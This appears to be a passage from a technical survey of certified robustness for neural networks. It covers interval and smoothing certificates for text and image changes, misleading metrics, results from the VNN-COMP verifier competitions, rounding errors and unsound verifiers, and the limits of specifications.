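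*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) instead starts from a simplex whose corners are the altered inputs. A linear function on a simplex always reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, so here both limits would be 1.1. The paper applies this method to changes of both characters and words, and reports networks that are efficient to verify and about as accurate as ordinary ones.

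Jia and colleagues tested their networks with an attack that searches for harmful substitutions. The IMDB dataset consists of film reviews. In SNLI, the network judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, and the attacker may change only the second.

| Training | Accuracy under attack, IMDB | Accuracy under attack, SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| Data augmentation | 35% | 71% |
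| Certified training with IBP | 75% | 75% |

These figures are upper limits on robustness, not certified shares, but they show that the networks became more robust as well as easier to analyse. Augmentation did nearly as well on SNLI, where a single short sentence has far fewer versions, but much worse on the long reviews.

Interval training (IBP) has not worked on large language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP with BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

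Most certificates for larger models use randomised smoothing, with random word changes in place of Gaussian noise. Casadio and colleagues list several such methods, for models with up to about a billion weights, and note that the methods rely on data augmentation. Augmentation suits smoothing because the certificate depends on how many randomly altered copies the network classifies correctly, and augmentation trains the network on such copies. It is poorly suited to box certificates because they depend on the worst point in the box.

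Smoothing can also certify an answer against a limited number of word changes. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certified radius of d to mean that the answer stays the same whenever at most d words differ. Taken literally, this definition means that a radius of 1 around "the film is good" includes "the film is bad", for which a correct network should change its answer. The radius is therefore meaningful only with a rule about which words may replace which.

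### Rotating, scaling and relighting images

For image changes like rotation and brightening, the set of variants is easier to describe because a single number, such as the angle of rotation, determines the whole image.

If a photograph becomes brighter by an unknown amount of up to 0.1, all its pixel values rise by the same amount, so the difference between two neighbouring pixels stays the same. An ℓ∞ ε-ball with ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change independently, so that difference can change by as much as 0.2. The ball contains every brightened image, but also far more images that no change in lighting would produce.

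Rotation and scaling are harder because the new pixels fall between the old ones, so the computer has to interpolate. In a simple case, a striped row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 slides left by t, where t is between 0 and 1. The first pixel becomes t and the second 1 − t, so their sum is always 1. A box over the whole range of t bounds each pixel separately between 0 and 1, which allows the sum to be anything from 0 to 2. If a verifier splits the range of t into ten equal pieces and draws a box for each, every box limits the sum to between 0.9 and 1.1.

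Such cutting gives tight regions but requires many proofs per image, which made it hard to use in training. A verifier that needs one minute per image would take about five weeks to go through 50,000 training images once. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier for graphics processors that is between 60 and 42,600 times faster than earlier ones. At those speeds, the same pass would take between just over a minute and 14 hours.

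This verifier let Yang and colleagues include the certificate in the training loss. They describe the result as the first deterministic certified training for geometric changes. On several datasets, their networks had the best certified robustness and clean accuracy among methods with deterministic guarantees. They also verified a network for autonomous driving. Some of the gain may come from tighter bounds rather than greater robustness, as with IBP for ε-balls.

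*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had already used a statistical method to certify classifiers on ImageNet. The method adds random noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels and takes the classifier's most common prediction over the rotated copies. Interpolation is again a problem, because rotating an image by 10 degrees and then back does not restore it exactly. A certificate computed for the rotated image therefore does not automatically apply to the original. Pixel noise avoids this because if one image lies in another's ε-ball, the second also lies in the first's.

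Changes such as a different background or style have no numeric setting to vary, as rotation and brightness do. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses models that embed images and text in the same space, so a phrase can mark the direction in which an image's meaning changes. The method certifies that the network's answer stays the same as the embedding moves within the subspace for that change. The guarantee assumes that these directions capture what the words mean, so the embedding gap applies to images too.

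## When does a higher certified share mean a better network?

A higher certified share is good evidence of a better network if clean accuracy has not fallen and the property, ε, test inputs, verifier and time limit are the same. Otherwise the rise may come from how researchers measured it. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned older training methods for a fairer comparison, several reported advances shrank. Verifiers also sometimes produce false proofs.

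### A classifier that always gives the same answer

Suppose every weight of an image classifier is zero, and a constant in the last layer gives "cat" a score of 1 and every other class a score of 0. The classifier answers "cat" whatever the input, so no attack can change its answer, and any verifier can prove this at once. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it would get these results:

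| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Images whose predicted class provably stays the same in the ε-ball | 100% |
| Images with standard robustness (the outputs move by at most δ) | 100% |
| Correctly classified images that are certified | 100% |
| Unstable ReLUs | 0 |
| Certified accuracy | 10% |
| Clean accuracy | 10% |

It scores 100% only on measures that either ignore the correct class or leave out misclassified images. Cordeiro and colleagues even define robustness as standard robustness.

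Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so a useless classifier usually scores low on it. This check is weaker when one class is much more common than the others. If 95% of the scans in a medical dataset are healthy, a classifier that always answers "healthy" has a certified accuracy of 95% at every ε. Readers then need the certified accuracy for each class.

Certified accuracy also has to be considered together with clean accuracy because most inputs may never be attacked. Suppose network A has 80% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy, while network B has 70% and 65%. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the inputs, A is certain to get at least 80 − 20q percent right and B at least 70 − 5q percent. These bounds are equal at q = 2/3, so B has the better guarantee only if the attacker perturbs more than two-thirds of the inputs.

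### Choosing ε, the verifier and the images

At ε = 0, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy. As ε grows, the share of images on which a given network is robust cannot rise. Each reported figure gives certified accuracy at a single ε, and the ranking of two networks can change with ε. Among the smoothed classifiers described earlier, training against a weak attack gave higher certified accuracy at radius 0.25, but training against a stronger attack did better at 0.75.

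On one benchmark in the 2026 competition, the certified share for the same networks and images ranged from 0% to 45% depending on the verifier. The benchmark has 60 robustness properties to check on six networks trained with MTL-IBP. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the properties, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, proved none.

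The choice of images matters just as much. The benchmark's designer picked 18 of the 60 cases because α,β-CROWN had failed to decide them within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, where the limit averaged six minutes, the tool left 37% of the cases undecided, compared with 5% on the networks' full test sets. SuperSimple also proved no cases on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 photographs, largely because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, had removed the images that a simple linear method could certify. On a malware benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 cases, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

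### Comparing trade-off curves

Certified training methods have settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the weight α in MTL-IBP. Researchers usually publish one network per method and dataset. Kaulen and colleagues criticise this practice because which method performs best can depend on the settings chosen. Researchers also choose settings with different aims. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, the developers of MTL-IBP tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, and most researchers don't disclose their aim in their papers.

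Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front consists of the networks that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. To find it, they proceed as follows:

1. Allow a wide range for every setting, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the ε used in training and the strength of the attack.
2. Let an optimiser try 100 combinations, choosing each one in light of the earlier results and aiming for both measures at once. Repeat this with three random seeds.
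3. During the search, estimate certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers.
4. Run α,β-CROWN on the best networks only, after dropping near-duplicates, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

They applied this procedure to IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, and then merged the four fronts to see which methods contributed the best networks.

| Dataset and ε | Best at high clean accuracy | Best at high certified accuracy |
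|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | MTL-IBP, by a small margin |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP and CROWN-IBP | SABR and MTL-IBP |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | MTL-IBP |

The ranking changed most at 8/255. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, pure IBP had almost six points less clean accuracy than MTL-IBP. After retuning, all four methods gave broadly similar results, and IBP, the oldest, was among the best for anyone who puts clean accuracy first. IBP improved mainly because the optimiser gave more weight to the ordinary loss on clean images than earlier researchers had. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

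At smaller radii, the newer methods also outperformed their published results. On CIFAR-10, SABR gained more than one point on both measures, and on TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points on both. CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy at 2/255.

Tuning can matter more than a new method. The 2026 competition includes a CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP, using the same software as this study. Its clean accuracy is 83.54%, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 is 66.04%. Both figures are higher than those reported for the same seven-layer design trained with CC-Dist and AD-CERT, the two newer methods that learn from a robust teacher. With equal tuning, those methods might score higher again.

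The retuned results are probably somewhat too good, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they instead chose settings on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, every front was worse. They take this as proof that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance. But if that fifth was held out of training, part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

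The time limit affected the comparison much less. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. At 2/255, it reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP from 1,311 hours to 208, and for SABR from 1,585 to 227. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of raising time limits to gain a few more proofs.

### Can a certificate be wrong?

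Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds the result of every operation. Jia and Rinard have reported discrepancies of this kind, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. An extreme example shows how a correct proof can fail in practice. Suppose the margin is

(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 − 0.5,

with x between 0.9 and 1.1. In exact arithmetic the margin is at least 0.4, so the property holds. But near 100 million, the usual 32-bit number format can represent only every eighth whole number. The computer rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000, the margin comes out as −0.5, and the network misclassifies every input in the region.

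A verifier can allow for this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, the first sum then lies between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008. The lower limit on the margin is therefore −0.5, and the proof correctly fails. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of PyRAT claimed without qualification that their tool is sound for rounded arithmetic. In 2026 they restricted the claim to ordinary processors, not the faster graphics processors.

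Rounding also causes disputes about counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that were outside the specified limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could offer a counterexample just outside those limits, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026 the input has had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

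Programming errors are harder to catch, because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult cases. In 2023, the Marabou team reported proofs for 100% of the competition's vision-transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

The organisers still use that benchmark. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but its lead is surprising because on the CIFAR-100 benchmark it proved 35 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The designers of the 200-case benchmark had removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed and earn full points.

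Another entrant, SobolBox, tests sampled inputs and searches near the most promising ones, so its developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The competition still accepted 204 of these verdicts as correct in the main track.

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark in which a false proof can be recognised:

1. For half of the examples, pick a random point in the ε-ball and assign it a wrong class.
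2. Train the network to give that point the wrong class, while adversarial training makes the network robust elsewhere in the ball.
3. Stop increasing the wrong class's lead once it reaches a small fixed value, because a bigger lead makes the point easier to find.
4. Keep only the cases where the network really misclassifies the planted point and a stronger attack finds no counterexample.

The other half have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false. Zhou and colleagues used 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Strong attacks on these networks also fail in balls known to contain a counterexample, so attack accuracy can overstate robustness.

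The 2026 competition's version has 60 cases, and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples in 45 of them. CORA found none, but it left those 45 cases undecided instead of wrongly reporting them as verified. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one, though the published counts don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

Benchmarks of this kind can reveal a bug but can't show that a particular proof is right. A proof-producing verifier records each proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the two-neuron toy network in the section on why verifiers fail, the record would list two cases, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, with the calculation y = 0.5 for each. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is correct.

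Independent checks may become more important as AI systems write more of the verifiers. Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in the 2026 competition with no penalties. But having no penalties in a competition is weaker evidence than a checked proof, as SobolBox's accepted verdicts show.

Zhou and colleagues object that existing proof production works only with a specific verifier, so it can't test most others. Ladner and colleagues see requiring such proofs from all competitors as a long-term goal. ACT's developers use a less demanding check, which compares neuron outputs from real runs of the network with the limits the verifier computed for them. If the limits on a neuron are 0 and 1 but some input in the ball makes it output 1.2, the verifier has a bug.

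### What a correct certificate does not cover

The certified share on a random sample of test images is a fair estimate for new images from the same source, but not for images from a different camera or country. When the network is in use, the correct class of a new image is unknown, so a verifier can prove only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball, and the classifier that always answers "cat" would pass that check on every image.

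Requiring robustness around every possible input would not solve the problem, because no useful classifier can satisfy it. If the class never changed within ε of any input, we could move from any image to any other in steps shorter than ε without changing the class, so every image would have the same class. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a weaker requirement that allows a change of class only for inputs close to the decision boundary. This requirement lets images have different classes, but a network can meet it and still be confidently wrong over a wide region.

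The certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the specification. At ε = 8/255, for example, it would not apply to an image in which a single pixel changes by 9/255. Specifications based on realistic changes can be extremely narrow too. In one competition benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees.

Some specifications miss part of what their designers presumably want. In the competition's object-detection benchmark, the property holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the object, even if the network also reports any number of objects that aren't there. Another benchmark is meant to check that a generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance. A second network estimates that distance, so if it makes the same mistake throughout the region being verified, the proof can succeed even though the pictures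 are wrong.

People can also make mistakes when writing the specification. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the competition's older format required users to negate the property by hand, and that a robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics filled a couple of thousand lines. The format also had no formally defined meaning. A new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing, which should prevent some errors but can't show that the requirement is the right one.

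### How large are the networks?

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million weights, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks.

| Network | Weights | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
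| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |

The VGGNet16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the 18 cases change only one pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller. Their designers used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced one type of normalisation to make proofs easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN, given 100 seconds per case, left 77 of the 200 cases undecided at ε = 1/255. These cases are harder than average because the benchmark leaves out the easy ones.

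Large language models are also transformers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than two million times as many as the larger of these vision transformers. The proofs in the competition's text benchmark cover only the small classifiers that run after the language model, not the language model itself.
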